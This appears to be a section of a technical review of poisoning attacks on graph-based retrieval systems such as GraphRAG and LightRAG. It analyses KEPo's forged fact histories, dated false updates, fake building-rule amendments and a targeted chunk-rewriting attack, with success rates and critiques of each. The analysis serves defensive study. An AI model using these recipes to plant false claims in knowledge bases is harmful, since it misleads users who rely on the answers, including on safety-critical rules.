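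### What the dates contribute

Liang and colleagues removed GRAGPoison's devices one at a time, in a version of the attack where the attacker knows the graph. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points:

| Device removed | MuSiQue | Geographical | Medical | Cyber-security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later date | −19.4 | −15.8 | −4.9 | −32.9 | −18.3 |
| Reason for the change | −5.6 | −6.4 | −10.7 | −23.5 | −11.6 |
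| Statement that the old relation no longer holds | −7.5 | −8.5 | −10.7 | −1.1 | −7.0 |
| Similar replacement entity | −6.9 | −7.4 | −3.9 | −2.6 | −5.2 |
| Spreading the text over chunks | −3.2 | −2.2 | −7.8 | −3.5 | −4.2 |

The full attack succeeded 88.5 percent of the time on average. The date was the most important of the story's three parts on three of the four question sets and the least important on the medical questions. The parts also overlap, because a text without a date can still say that Stuxnet no longer uses DLL Injection. The 18.3 points therefore measure what the date adds to a claim of change, and the claim as a whole may contribute more.

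Liang and colleagues chose dates after the end of the answering model's training data. They argue that the model then relies less on its training data, which doesn't cover later events. This would matter only for subjects that the training data covered. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of placing the false fact after the true one. Testing dates after the true fact but before the end of the training data would help separate the two.

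### KEPo's forged history

Chen and colleagues designed an attack called Knowledge Evolution Poison (KEPo), which presents a false claim as an update to a real fact. The attacker first asks the target system the question and notes its answer. A language model takes a fact from that answer and dates it, guessing if necessary. It then writes the false fact with a later date and a short account of how it replaced the old one. Finally, it invents an earlier stage that led up to the real fact. The finished text presents all three stages in chronological order and credits the false fact to an authoritative-sounding source.

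In their published example, the question is how doctors diagnose and monitor rectal cancer. The planted text starts with research on PET scans in the early 2000s, then describes MRI and colonoscopy as standard practice, and ends with a fictitious 2024 report that recommends PET scans and genetic profiling over both.

The history names real entities alongside the false ones, so the extractor can link the new nodes to an existing community. GRAGPoison also creates such a link because its false relation starts at a real entity, so the link is unlikely to be KEPo's only advantage over GRAGPoison.

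### Does the history make the falsehood more believable?

Chen and colleagues also argue that the history makes the false fact less surprising to a language model. They measure surprise by conditional perplexity:

$$\text{C-PPL}(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)^{-1/|Y|}$$

Here $X$ is the text the model has already read, $Y$ is the text that follows, $p(Y \mid X)$ is the probability the model gives $Y$ after reading $X$, and $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in $Y$. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. More predictable text has a lower perplexity.

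Let $f$ be the true fact, $f^*$ the false one and $L$ the account that leads from one to the other. The probability of the account and the false fact together is

$$p(L, f^* \mid f) = p(L \mid f)\; p(f^* \mid L, f)$$

Chen and colleagues assume that the false fact is almost certain once the model has read the account, so the last factor is about 1. They also assume that $L$ is about as long as $f^*$, with $l$ tokens each, and that $L$ is the more probable of the two after $f$. They conclude that

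$$\text{C-PPL}(L, f^* \mid f) \approx p(L \mid f)^{-1/(2l)} < p(f^* \mid f)^{-1/(2l)} < p(f^* \mid f)^{-1/l} = \text{C-PPL}(f^* \mid f)$$

The second inequality comes entirely from dividing by twice the length. Suppose the false fact has 40 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, so its perplexity is 10. Now suppose an equally improbable 40-token account is placed in front of it. Under Chen and colleagues' assumption, the total probability stays the same but is spread over 80 tokens. The perplexity therefore improves by about two thirds, to $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2), even though the account is no easier to believe than the false fact alone.

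Assuming near certainty is also unrealistic, because the model would have to predict the false sentence almost word for word. If it gave each of the 40 tokens a probability of one half, which is still generous, the whole sentence would have a probability of about one in a trillion. The perplexity of the combined text would then be about 4.5. That is still below 10, so the conclusion can hold under a weaker assumption, but low perplexity doesn't show that the false fact is credible, because any predictable padding lowers it. The full KEPo text even includes the true fact, which the formula treats as text the model has already read.

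Neither entity extraction nor local search calculates perplexity, and Chen and colleagues report no measurements of it. The evidence for KEPo is therefore how often the attack works.

### How often KEPo succeeds

These success rates are for local search in nano-GraphRAG, a simplified implementation of GraphRAG. The last column covers only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack.

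| Attack | Fiction | Cancer guidelines | MuSiQue | Average | Average, previously correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEPo | 70.3% | 63.2% | 83.2% | 72.2% | 63.1% |
| CorruptRAG | 48.5% | 34.2% | 79.7% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| GRAGPoison | 52.4% | 28.7% | 80.2% | 53.8% | 48.6% |
| PoisonedRAG | 51.5% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 40.1% | 31.5% |

KEPo beat GRAGPoison by 18 points on average but by only 3 on MuSiQue. Its lead over CorruptRAG, which also calls the correct answer outdated, shrinks when counting only questions that were answered correctly before the attack. On those questions, the lead was about 4 points on both MuSiQue and the cancer guidelines, and 25 points on fiction. The fiction result is odd because the books predate the twentieth century and their plots can't have changed since.

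Against plain RAG, all four attacks succeeded about 80 percent of the time. The forged history seems to help mainly when planted text passes through a graph before it can affect the answer, although differences may be harder to see when every attack succeeds this often. KEPo succeeded much less often on global search, and linking several false stories raised its success rate on local search by only about one point.

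The attack doesn't seem to depend on a particular answering model. With models from the Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Llama families, its success rate on LightRAG's local search stayed between 57 and 76 percent across the three question sets, and most of that variation came from the questions.

The planted text also does not have to outrank the truth. On the cancer questions, LightRAG's local search ranked it first only 4.9 percent of the time but placed it in the top ten 69.1 percent of the time. The attack succeeded on 57.4 percent of these questions. If it could succeed only when the planted text was in the top ten, the model followed that text in about 83 percent of those cases.

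### Removing parts of the history

Chen and colleagues tested the two connecting accounts by leaving them out. These are the results for LightRAG's local search on the fiction questions:

| Version of the text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full history | 63.3% |
| Without the account from the invented past to the real fact | 45.4% |
| Without the account from the real fact to the false one | 46.5% |
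| Without either account | 36.6% |

With both accounts removed, KEPo did no better than PoisonedRAG, which succeeded 36.8 percent of the time in the same setting. The shortened text should still attribute the false fact to a recent source and say that the correct answer is wrong. Its main omission is that the correct answer used to be right. This fits the idea that claiming a fact has changed works better than flatly contradicting it.

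But the account of the invented past mattered just as much, even though it ends before anything false replaces the real fact and so can't directly support the claim that the fact has changed. Removing the account also leaves less text and fewer links, which may explain part of the loss. In a separate test on GraphRAG, success rose quickly until the planted text reached about 100 words, and texts under 60 words did poorly. Replacing each account with neutral text of the same length would show how much the history itself matters.

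### Invented amendments to building rules

Building regulations change often, so a false update to them looks routine. One tester wrote three fake amendment notices dated 2026, each changing one value, and added them to LightRAG. He asked about each value three times in the main index and three times in a larger index of 70 documents that included genuine amendments.

| Rule | True value → false value | Answers scored correct | Answers scored partly correct |
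|---|---|---|---|
| Travel distance in a small block of flats | 4.5 m → 3.5 m | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Width of certain escape stairs | 800 mm → 900 mm | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Height of guarding at roof edges | 1,100 mm → 1,000 mm | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

All 18 answers gave the false value as current and said that a 2026 amendment had replaced the old rule. Yet the automatic scoring marked 10 of them correct and recorded no successful attacks, because it checked for the true value, which the answers still gave as the rule in an earlier edition. Someone who followed the answer about roof edges would build the guarding 10 centimetres too low.

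Chen and colleagues' judge checked whether an answer supported the attacker's claim, so it would probably have counted many of these as successes. A benchmark that only checks for the correct value can miss this kind of attack.

Three hand-picked cases can't establish a success rate. Every answer cited the fake notice, which LightRAG could retrieve as an ordinary chunk, so the test doesn't show whether merged descriptions alone would have conveyed the change.

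The system also confused versions when nobody was attacking it. Eighteen days before some genuine amendments came into force, He asked 12 questions about editions and dates. In each of the two larger indexes, one of the five answers checked for this error presented a future rule as current. One of these answers cited the amendment booklet but left out its start date. Answers from both indexes were correct when He asked directly whether a rule was in force. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the model can use a date but doesn't always mention it.

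### How systems choose between old and new claims

A system that ignored all updates would stop these attacks but would be useless for questions about current rules. In He's test with a genuine amendment, the model answered most questions correctly by treating the newer document as current, just as it had with the fake notices.

Several recent systems build this preference into the graph. *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes one where the operator lists relation types that cannot both hold between the same two entities, such as being allies and being enemies. When a later document states a conflicting relation, the system marks the earlier one as superseded and hides it from ordinary searches. Because few texts state dates, "later" means indexed later, so an attacker whose document is indexed last would not need to invent a date.

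This rule would not apply to the claim that Stuxnet uses Process Hollowing, because that relation ends at a different entity from the true one. It might apply to a claim that Stuxnet abandoned DLL Injection, if the operator had listed "uses" and "abandoned" as incompatible. The true relation would then disappear from ordinary searches, which is worse than in Microsoft's graph, where it would remain available. But the system keeps superseded relations, along with the time each was superseded, so an investigator could find and reverse the change.

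Rajah also found that answering models rely heavily on dates. On a test of long chat histories, showing the model the period when each relation held raised accuracy on questions about time from 49.6 to 88.1 percent. A false date would presumably influence answers to a similar degree.

*MoM* (2026), another memory system, keeps the most recently written value and leaves backdated reports and sources of unequal authority to future work. Under this rule, a false value stays in place until someone states the true one again, so facts that documents seldom repeat would stay wrong the longest. Rajah, Rusu and colleagues (2026) blamed a rule that keeps the earlier value instead for some of the poor results of their own memory graph.

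More detailed dates help when the documents are truthful. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) describes a system that timestamps each relation and merges new documents into the graph by time. But as *NuggetIndex* points out, a document's publication date can't always supply that timestamp, because a document from 2023 may describe events from 2020. The system then has to rely on dates in the text, which an attacker can write freely.

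A timestamp also can't show whether a fact can change. *Time is Not a Label* (2026) addresses this problem with a system that learns to distinguish permanent relations from temporary ones. That could help against a false update to the year Stuxnet came to light or to the plot of an old novel, but not against one to the required width of a staircase, because a regulator can change that.

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns against always letting the newest statement override older ones. A new statement may replace an old one, correct a mistake, or hold in a different context while the old one remains true. Attackers can imitate these cases. KEPo and the fake amendments present false claims as replacements, while He's version of GRAGPoison claimed that a different rule applied in a particular context. A fake amendment can have the same form, date and wording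 as a genuine one, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the text, such as confirmation that the regulator published it.

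## How a false claim gets into community summaries

A false relation, dated or not, reaches a community summary only if clustering puts both of its entities in the same community and the relation fits into the prompt from which the model writes the summary. The claim can also get in through the description of a real entity, such as the merged description of Stuxnet that already mentions Process Hollowing.

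### Which community the false relation joins

The Leiden algorithm starts with every entity on its own and moves entities between communities as long as this raises modularity. It follows from the formula for modularity that joining two groups $a$ and $b$ raises it only if

$$w_{ab} > \frac{d_a d_b}{2W}$$

Here $w_{ab}$ is the weight of the edges between the groups, $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the sums of their weighted degrees, and $W$ is the weight of all edges. The right-hand side is roughly the weight expected between the groups by chance.

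An entity with a single link always passes this test. Suppose Process Hollowing's only edge has weight 1 and leads to Stuxnet. Then $w_{ab}$ and $d_a$ are both 1, and the right-hand side is the Stuxnet group's share of all the degrees in the graph, which is less than 1. A lone false relation therefore ends up in the same community as Stuxnet. The true relation may not, because DLL Injection has other links that may place it in a different community.

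The original four-entity graph is small enough to work out the best division by hand. In the table, each planted relation has a weight of 1, and the true relation between Stuxnet and DLL Injection gains 1 for each document that states it. Each supporting entity has one link to Stuxnet and one to Process Hollowing, as in GRAGPoison's default setting.

| Planted text | Documents with the true relation | Communities with the highest modularity |
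|---|---|---|
| One false relation | 2 | Stuxnet and Process Hollowing; DLL Injection and its countermeasures |
| One false relation | 3 or more | All five entities together |
| False relation and five supporting entities | 2 or 3 | Stuxnet and all the planted entities; DLL Injection and its countermeasures |
| False relation and five supporting entities | 4 or more | Stuxnet, DLL Injection and its countermeasures; the planted entities by themselves |

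The first and third rows are the worst for the user because the false relation is inside Stuxnet's community, while the true one now connects two communities and belongs to neither. Stuxnet's own description may still mention DLL Injection.

In the last row, the planted entities have too many links to each other for their links to Stuxnet to offset, so they form a small separate community. The false relation then connects two communities and is left out of both. Supporting relations can therefore weaken the attack here, although they raise the false relation's rank in local search. The outcome depends on how often legitimate documents repeat the true information.

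In a large corpus, $W$ is much bigger, so almost any link is more than chance would predict. If $W$ were 20,000 and the degrees in Stuxnet's group added up to 200, the expected weight between that group and the six planted entities would be only 0.08, while the actual weight is 6. The group and the planted entities would probably share a community at the top level. But the software then divides each large community again using only the edges inside it, so $W$ becomes small and divisions like those in the table become likely at the lower levels.

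### What the model reads before it writes a summary

Edge and colleagues describe how the system fills the prompt for a leaf community, one that it has not divided further. It sorts the community's relations by combined degree, the same measure that local search uses. Starting with the highest, it adds the descriptions of each relation and its two entities, along with any separately extracted claims about them, until it reaches the token limit.

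They set the limit at 8,000 tokens, while Mintlify lists a default of 16,000. A leaf community of ten entities has at most 45 connected pairs, which makes 55 descriptions, or 5,500 tokens at 100 tokens each. The limit therefore matters mainly when descriptions are long or the algorithm can't split a large community.

If all the descriptions in a higher-level community fit in the context window, the system summarizes them the same way. If they don't, it ranks the communities inside it by the total length of their descriptions. It replaces the longest set with the summary already written for that community, then the next longest, until everything fits.

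### The Stuxnet example at two levels

To keep the numbers small, suppose the prompt has room for 1,000 tokens, each entity description takes 150 and each relation description takes 100. The degrees come from the larger Stuxnet graph used earlier, and all the entities are in one leaf community. The table shows the order in which the system adds relations, with combined degrees in brackets.

| Without supporting entities | Tokens so far | With three supporting entities | Tokens so far |
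|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet and DLL Injection (17) | 400 | Stuxnet and DLL Injection (20) | 400 |
| DLL Injection and Behavior Prevention on Endpoint (14) | 650 | Stuxnet and Process Hollowing, false (15) | 650 |
| DLL Injection and API Monitoring (13) | 900 | DLL Injection and Behavior Prevention on Endpoint (14) | 900 |
| Stuxnet and Process Hollowing, false (9) | 1,150, over the limit | DLL Injection and API Monitoring (13) | 1,150, over the limit |

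In the first case, the false relation doesn't fit, and the summary might read:

> Stuxnet uses DLL Injection to run its code inside trusted processes. Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates this technique, and API Monitoring detects it.

This assumes that Stuxnet's description is clean. If merging has already added Process Hollowing to it, the claim enters the prompt with the first relation.

In the second case, the false relation takes the place of a real countermeasure:

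> Stuxnet uses DLL Injection and Process Hollowing to run its code inside trusted processes. Behavior Prevention on Endpoint mitigates DLL Injection.

Suppose the parent community also contains two other leaf communities, one about Stuxnet's targets with 700 tokens of descriptions and one about its discovery with 400, and each community's summary takes 250 tokens. The techniques community has the longest descriptions in both cases, with 1,150 tokens in the first and 2,200 in the second, so the system replaces them with a summary first. The total is then 1,350 tokens, which is still too many, so the system also replaces the descriptions in the targets community. The remaining 900 tokens fit.

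The model that writes the parent summary therefore receives information about the techniques only from the lower summary. In the first case, the false relation is gone, but in the second, the input includes a finished sentence that names Process Hollowing alongside DLL Injection.

A relation cut from a leaf summary for lack of space can't return at a higher level if the limit stays the same, because its community's descriptions are too long to fit even by themselves and the system has to use the summary instead. But if the planted entities formed a small community, with only 400 tokens of descriptions, the parent prompt could include those in full while reducing the real techniques to a summary. Edge and colleagues do not explain what happens to relations between two communities when a summary replaces the descriptions of one of them.

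A claim that fits into the prompt may still be left out of the summary. In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) compared model-written summaries with a template that lists every entity and relation in a community. They built their graphs from relations that people had annotated by hand, which ruled out extraction errors. With Leiden communities, the system recovered 11.7 percent of the correct answers to biomedical questions when it used model-written summaries and 24.4 percent when it used the template. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the figures were 18.3 and 22.9 percent.

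In the experiment, the model often left out important facts or added irrelevant or invented ones. The percentages don't measure omissions directly, because they also depend on whether the search found the right passage. The experiment also did not include planted falsehoods. The model is presumably about as likely to omit a false relation as a true one, unless it recognizes the relation as false.

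### How much detail each level can hold

In Edge and colleagues' podcast index, summaries quickly run out of space towards the top of the hierarchy. The last column divides all 8,564 entities by the number of summaries.

| Level | Summaries | Total length compared with the transcripts | Average tokens per summary | Entities per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 34 | 2.6% | 784 | 252 |
| Second | 367 | 22.2% | 615 | 23 |
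| Third | 969 | 55.8% | 584 | 9 |
| Lowest tested | 1,310 | 73.5% | 570 | 7 |

Community summaries are similar in length at every level, but those near the top cover far more entities. The lowest level has about 87 summary tokens per entity, enough to state a false relation in full, while the top level has about three. A planted claim would have to concern something central to its community to be mentioned in a top-level summary.

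Global search normally reads the summaries from one preset level, according to a Microsoft post about a newer option. The newer option starts at the top level and skips any branch whose summary the model rates as irrelevant to the question. A false claim lower down would then be read only if the model rated the summaries above it as relevant. Edge and colleagues call the top level 0, but Mintlify uses 0 for the leaves, so operators who choose a level by number need to check which numbering applies.

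A single level may not cover the whole graph. *ReTAG* (2025), which describes a modified version of GraphRAG, points out that some communities stop dividing earlier than others. A search of the lower levels can miss these communities and any false claims in them. *ReTAG* avoids this by copying such communities into every level below, and Edge and colleagues did something similar in their experiments.

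### What a summary keeps of sources and doubts

Besides the overview and findings, the prompt that Edge and colleagues published requires the model to rate the potential severity of the community's impact from 0 to 10. A false claim about a dangerous technique could raise this rating. The prompt does not require the model to assess how reliable the sources are or whether they disagree.

The community summary prompt instructs the model not to make anything up and to leave out information without supporting evidence. But that evidence consists of records in the graph, including any planted relations, so a model that follows the instruction can still repeat the false claim and cite it correctly.

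The model has to list the numbers of the records that support each point, with at most five in one reference and "+more" for the rest. But the prompt's example, about a march at a plaza, teaches the model that it can attach references to its own speculation. None of the records shown in the example mentions unrest, yet the sample summary warns of possible public disorder and cites record numbers after the warning.

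An investigator can still trace a reference back to a document, but only indirectly. According to Microsoft's *Outputs* page, which describes the index tables, the table of summaries has no column for chunks or documents. The investigator has to look up the cited entity or relation, find the chunks listed for it, and then find the documents those chunks came from.

In the Stuxnet example, the path leads to document D if the model cites the false relation, because that relation's record lists only the chunk from D. If the model cites the Stuxnet entity instead, the path leads to A, B and D without showing which one mentioned Process Hollowing. For an entity that appears in hundreds of chunks, the reference narrows the search very little.

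A parent summary can cite a lower summary, and the model that answers a global question cites only summaries, so an investigator may have to trace an answer through two or more summaries before reaching a relation. The short record numbers are also specific to one indexing run, so an old answer's references may not match the records after the operator rebuilds the index.

The standard entity and relation records have a description but no field for whether it is true. Microsoft provides that field only for claims, which are extracted separately. The model can mark each claim as true, false or suspected, and record start and end dates and a short piece of the source text. Claim extraction is off by default, and the mark is the model's own judgement.

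Words such as "may" and "reportedly" are the only other trace of uncertainty. The published prompt for final answers includes an instruction to preserve modal verbs such as "may", but the prompt for summaries does not. If the model changes "may use Process Hollowing" to "uses Process Hollowing" while writing a summary, the later instruction can't restore the uncertainty.

### An attack that starts from a community

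In the targeted attack by Wen and colleagues, the attacker picks an entity from the question and looks for the community where a small edit should have the most effect. Each community that contains the entity gets a vulnerability score:

$$V = \frac{(1 + D_e)(1 + C_e)}{\log(1 + \text{TLen})}$$

$D_e$ is the entity's degree within the community. $C_e$ is its betweenness centrality, which measures how often the entity lies on the shortest path between two others. $\text{TLen}$ is the length of the community's summary. The score is high when the entity has many links, connects other entities and belongs to a community with a short summary. Wen and colleagues argue that an edit then affects more of the summary and that the attacker has less text to change.

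But the length makes little difference because the formula uses its logarithm. Going from 570 to 784 tokens, the averages for the lowest and top levels of the podcast index, would reduce the score by about 5 percent. Raising the entity's degree from 6 to 7 would increase it by 14 percent. The attacker rewrites source chunks, not the summary, so a short summary doesn't mean less editing.

Each entity belongs to at most one community per level, so choosing an entity's community by this score amounts to choosing a level of the hierarchy. A parent community contains all the relations of the smaller communities inside it, so the entity's degree stays the same or increases towards the top. Unless betweenness falls enough to offset this, the score will favour large communities, even though Wen and colleagues consider small ones more vulnerable.

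After choosing a community, the attacker takes the target entity, its direct neighbours and the chunks that mention them. The attacker ranks these chunks by a second score, which is based 50 percent on how central the chunk's entity is in this small graph, 30 percent on how similar the chunk is to the question, and 20 percent on the chunk's emotional tone. A language model then rewrites the top chunks to change facts or tone while keeping the style, and the operator's system builds its index from the altered text.

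Wen and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft GraphRAG with *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia pages. They counted it as successful when a language model judged that the answer had changed as intended.

| Text | Targeted attack | PoisonedRAG | Average words changed by the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 155 |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | 89.5% | 68.9% | 325 |
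| Japanese asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 334 |
| Average | 91.3% | 70.4% | 271 |

The 48 changed words cited in the paper's introduction were the smallest edit to *The Little Prince*, and the average edit was three times as large. The success rate rose from 55.8 percent with one rewritten chunk to 81.3 percent with two and 91.2 percent with three, then levelled off. The paper does not identify the text these figures come from.

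Each text had only 20 to 30 questions. A 21-point gap across all three is still unlikely to be chance, but the exact rates should be treated with caution. For example, no whole number of successes out of 20 to 30 questions gives 91.2 percent. Wen and colleagues may have averaged several runs, but they do not say so.

The comparison also favours the targeted attack because it can rewrite the true statement, while PoisonedRAG adds false text and leaves the true statement in place. When the corpus is a single document, three chunks may contain every mention of a fact, which is less likely in a company's files.

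It is also unclear how much the vulnerability score contributes, because Wen and colleagues did not compare it with choosing a community at random. They did test different weights in the score that ranks chunks. The success rate was 65.3 percent with centrality alone, 58.2 percent with similarity alone and 51.7 percent with tone alone. Equal weights gave 89.8 percent, and the weights they chose improved on that by less than 1.5 percentage points.

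A more basic problem is that both scores require measurements from a graph, but Wen and colleagues write that the attacker has no access to the constructed graph. The first score also requires the length of a summary that the target system wrote. The attacker could index the same public page with the same software and measure the resulting graph, but Wen and colleagues do not describe this step or test how well scores from that copy would apply to the target's graph.

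An attacker's copy of the graph might work well enough when one Wikipedia page is the entire corpus. If the target also indexes private files, the attacker can't reproduce the entities and links from those files. Even with identical documents, the extracting model may produce different relations on another run. Many divisions of a sparse graph have nearly the same modularity, so small differences in the edges can lead to different communities.

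The experiment also does not show that the false claims entered the summaries. Wen and colleagues write that the altered text becomes embedded there, but for the targeted attack they measured only the final answers. In their formal description of GraphRAG, the answering model receives only the question and the relevant summaries. If their experiments worked that way, a 91 percent success rate would mean that the summaries usually contained the false claim. But they do not name the search mode, and Microsoft's local search would also give the model entity descriptions and the rewritten chunks. Reading the summaries at each level before and after the edits would have shown whether the false claims entered them.

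## Whether summarizing dilutes or amplifies falsehoods

One false sentence can matter even in a summary of hundreds of true ones, because a system may read that summary for far more questions than would ever retrieve the original passage. The harm depends on whether the claim survives into the summary, how many questions lead the system to read the summary, and how often the answering model then repeats the claim.

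### A simple calculation

Let $s$ be the probability that a false claim survives into the text a search reads, $n$ the number of questions for which the search reads that text, and $t$ the share of the resulting answers that repeat the claim when it is there. The expected number of false answers is

$$F = s \times n \times t$$

The values below are invented, for a planted claim that Stuxnet uses Process Hollowing:

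| | Local search | Global search |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim survives ($s$) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Questions that read the text ($n$) | 5 | 200 |
| Share of answers that repeat the claim ($t$) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Risk for each question ($s \times t$) | 56% | 3% |
| Expected false answers ($F$) | 2.8 | 6 |

A global question is about 19 times less likely than a local one to get a false answer, but global search still produces twice as many false answers in total. This result is sensitive to $t$, and global search would produce fewer false answers than local search if it repeated the claim in less than about 5 percent of its answers.

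Six false answers is only an average. The model writes the summary once and uses the same text to answer every global question, so there is a 70 percent chance of no false answers and a 30 percent chance of about 20.

### What a global search reads and discards

In Edge and colleagues' design, global search reads every community summary at the chosen level for every question, so a claim in any of them reaches the model each time. When Microsoft tested this on AP News articles, the search read about 1,500 summaries per question. The newer option, which skips branches that the model rates as irrelevant, read about 470 on average at the same level. At that rate, it would read a typical summary for about 31 percent of questions, and more often if the summary covers a subject that people often ask about.

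The newer option can also go deeper into the hierarchy, where summaries have room for detail. When Microsoft's researchers asked about trends in vaccination rates, the standard search gave no percentages. The newer one could go two levels further down, and its answer said that coverage among US kindergartners had dropped from 95.2 to 93.1 percent. A planted figure could reach an answer the same way, so this option may let more false details through even though it reads each one for fewer questions.

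*Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* describes a different rule, in which the search reads the reports at the chosen level and every level above it. A claim that survived into both a small community's report and its parent's would then reach the model twice. The paper's cost estimate implies that searching two levels below the top, rather than the top level alone, adds about 720 reports per question, yet the answers were similar in quality. Little of the added detail may have reached them.

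The search condenses the reports twice more before the user sees an answer. Microsoft's *Global Search*, a notebook with example settings, allows 12,000 tokens of reports per batch, 1,000 tokens for each partial answer and 12,000 tokens of partial answers in the final prompt. With these settings, the summaries of Edge and colleagues' podcast transcripts would need roughly the following:

| Level | Batches | Full-length partial answers that fit in the final prompt |
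|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 19 | 12 |
| Third | 48 | 12 |
| Lowest tested | 63 | 12 |

For a narrow question, the size limit on the final prompt hardly matters. If someone asks about Stuxnet, only the batch containing the summary of its community is likely to produce a high-scoring partial answer, and that answer will fit in the prompt. So a false claim is most likely to drop out earlier, when the model writes the community summary.

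A broad question about computer threats could produce a useful partial answer from most batches. At the lowest level, the search might have to discard four fifths of these answers. It keeps those with the highest helpfulness scores, which don't measure accuracy, so it could discard true details as well as false ones.

### How attacks perform on global search

Chen and colleagues provide the best direct comparison, because they ran the same attacks on both search modes. These are average success rates over their three question sets, counting only answers that supported the attacker's claim:

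| Attack | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | LightRAG, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 40.1% | 10.7% | 33.1% | 27.2% |
| CorruptRAG | 54.1% | 18.7% | 57.8% | 42.3% |
| GRAGPoison | 53.8% | 10.7% | 49.1% | 36.9% |
| KEPo | 72.2% | 31.7% | 65.3% | 50.3% |
| KEPo with linked stories | 73.1% | 33.1% | 67.0% | 52.1% |

Every attack succeeded less often on global search than on local search. On GraphRAG, the global success rate was only 20 to 45 percent of the local rate, compared with 73 to 82 percent on LightRAG.

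Chen and colleagues describe LightRAG's global search as ranking community reports, but it uses relation descriptions instead. Community summaries therefore can't explain why attacks do worse on that search, though they could explain some of the larger drop in attack success on GraphRAG.

Failure to retrieve the planted text doesn't explain the drop on LightRAG either. On the cancer questions, global search ranked KEPo's text in the top ten 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for local search. Yet the attack succeeded on only 42.5 percent of questions with global search, compared with 57.4 percent with local search. If the attack could succeed only when its text was in the top ten, then the answers followed that text in about 54 percent of the cases where it ranked there with global search, and 83 percent with local search.

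In every comparison, KEPo's success rate on LightRAG was 14 to 18 points lower on global search than on local search. The choice of answering model made little difference to this gap.

The quality of the planted text mattered more on global search than on local search. Chen and colleagues had four different models write the text. On the fiction questions, the gap between the best and worst models was 9.4 points on global search and 4.6 on local search. On the cancer questions, the gaps were 7.9 and 3.6 points, respectively.

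### Does the drop show dilution?

An attack can fail on global search simply because global search is bad at questions about specific facts. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, compared local and global search on clean documents. On Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions, the F1 score was 63.0 for local search and 54.5 for global search. On HotpotQA, the scores were 61.7 and 45.2. On questions about novels, local search answered 53.0 percent correctly and global search 39.2 percent. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (2025) likewise found that global search does poorly on details that are usually in a single passage.

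A system that fails to retrieve a true fact may also miss a false one. According to *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), global search returns a nearly empty answer when a document produces fewer than three or four communities. Chen and colleagues would count such an answer as a failed attack, but it would be a success under Liang and colleagues' untargeted measure.

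Chen and colleagues' success rates for previously correct questions are a fairer test of dilution, because they leave out questions that global search could never answer. The table gives these rates for GraphRAG, first on local search and then on global search:

| Attack | Fiction | Cancer guidelines | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 37.4% → 11.2% | 10.6% → 9.1% | 46.4% → 4.7% | 31.5% → 8.3% |
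| CorruptRAG | 34.6% → 22.3% | 46.3% → 26.7% | 75.5% → 7.2% | 52.1% → 18.7% |
| GRAGPoison | 38.5% → 11.8% | 29.4% → 11.5% | 77.8% → 4.3% | 48.6% → 9.2% |
| KEPo | 59.2% → 35.9% | 50.5% → 38.4% | 79.6% → 7.0% | 63.1% → 27.1% |

The averages fall by about the same proportion as before, so ordinary errors on clean documents don't explain the drop. But the averages combine very different results. On MuSiQue, every attack lost roughly nine tenths or more of its success. On the cancer questions, KEPo kept about three quarters of its success, and PoisonedRAG kept most of its success rate, which was already low.

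The type of question may explain this. The answers to MuSiQue questions are single facts at the end of a chain, and a community summary often has no room for them. The question about diagnosing and monitoring rectal cancer is closer to what a summary covers. A summary that is likely to include the true answer also has room for a false one on the same subject.

The low rates on MuSiQue could also come from the model's training. MuSiQue's questions concern general knowledge, so the model may have answered some correctly without the summaries. Planted text that never reached a summary would not change those answers. The fiction set uses lesser-known novels that the model is less likely to remember, and attacks on it lost less of their success. But a model would also know a good deal about cancer care, so this can't be the whole explanation.

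The two rates in each cell also come from different sets of questions, since local and global search don't answer the same ones correctly. Questions that global search gets right on clean documents may concern facts that many documents repeat, and those facts are harder to displace. Chen and colleagues don't report results for only the questions that both modes answered correctly, or either mode's accuracy on clean documents. On the cancer questions, CorruptRAG's success rate against global search was 19.6 percent over all questions and 26.7 percent over those previously answered correctly, so global search can have answered at most about 73 percent correctly on clean documents.

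Han and colleagues' results also give a reason to doubt that global search is cautious. One of their question sets includes questions that the documents can't answer, where the system should state that it lacks the information. Local search did so for 80.1 percent of these questions, plain RAG for 96.0 percent, and global search for only 19.3 percent. A system that answers without evidence might readily accept a planted claim if no summary contradicts it, though Han and colleagues did not test planted claims. Their global search also differed from Edge and colleagues' design because it picked summaries by similarity to the question.

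### How the tested software chose its summaries

Chen and colleagues attribute the low success rates to how global search ranks communities. They say global search compares the question with each community's summary, and a small amount of planted text can't make a whole community look relevant.

Microsoft's standard global search uses relevance only when the model scores its partial answers, without ranking the summaries beforehand. A planted claim that directly answers the question could get a high score.

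Chen and colleagues ran a different implementation, nano-GraphRAG. Its global search uses only the most "important and central" communities, with a default limit of 512, according to the project's page, *A simple, easy-to-hack GraphRAG implementation*. *NanoGraphrag原理和数据流讲解*, an informal Chinese-language guide to the code, explains that the software orders communities by how many chunks they draw on, relative to the community with the most, and by the importance rating in their reports. The model then writes scored partial answers, much as in Microsoft's version.

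If this description is right, the software doesn't compare the question with the summaries when it picks communities. An attacker could raise a community's position by planting many short documents that mention its entities. Microsoft's example settings attach an importance rank and an "occurrence weight" to each report, so repetition can also affect a report's prominence there.

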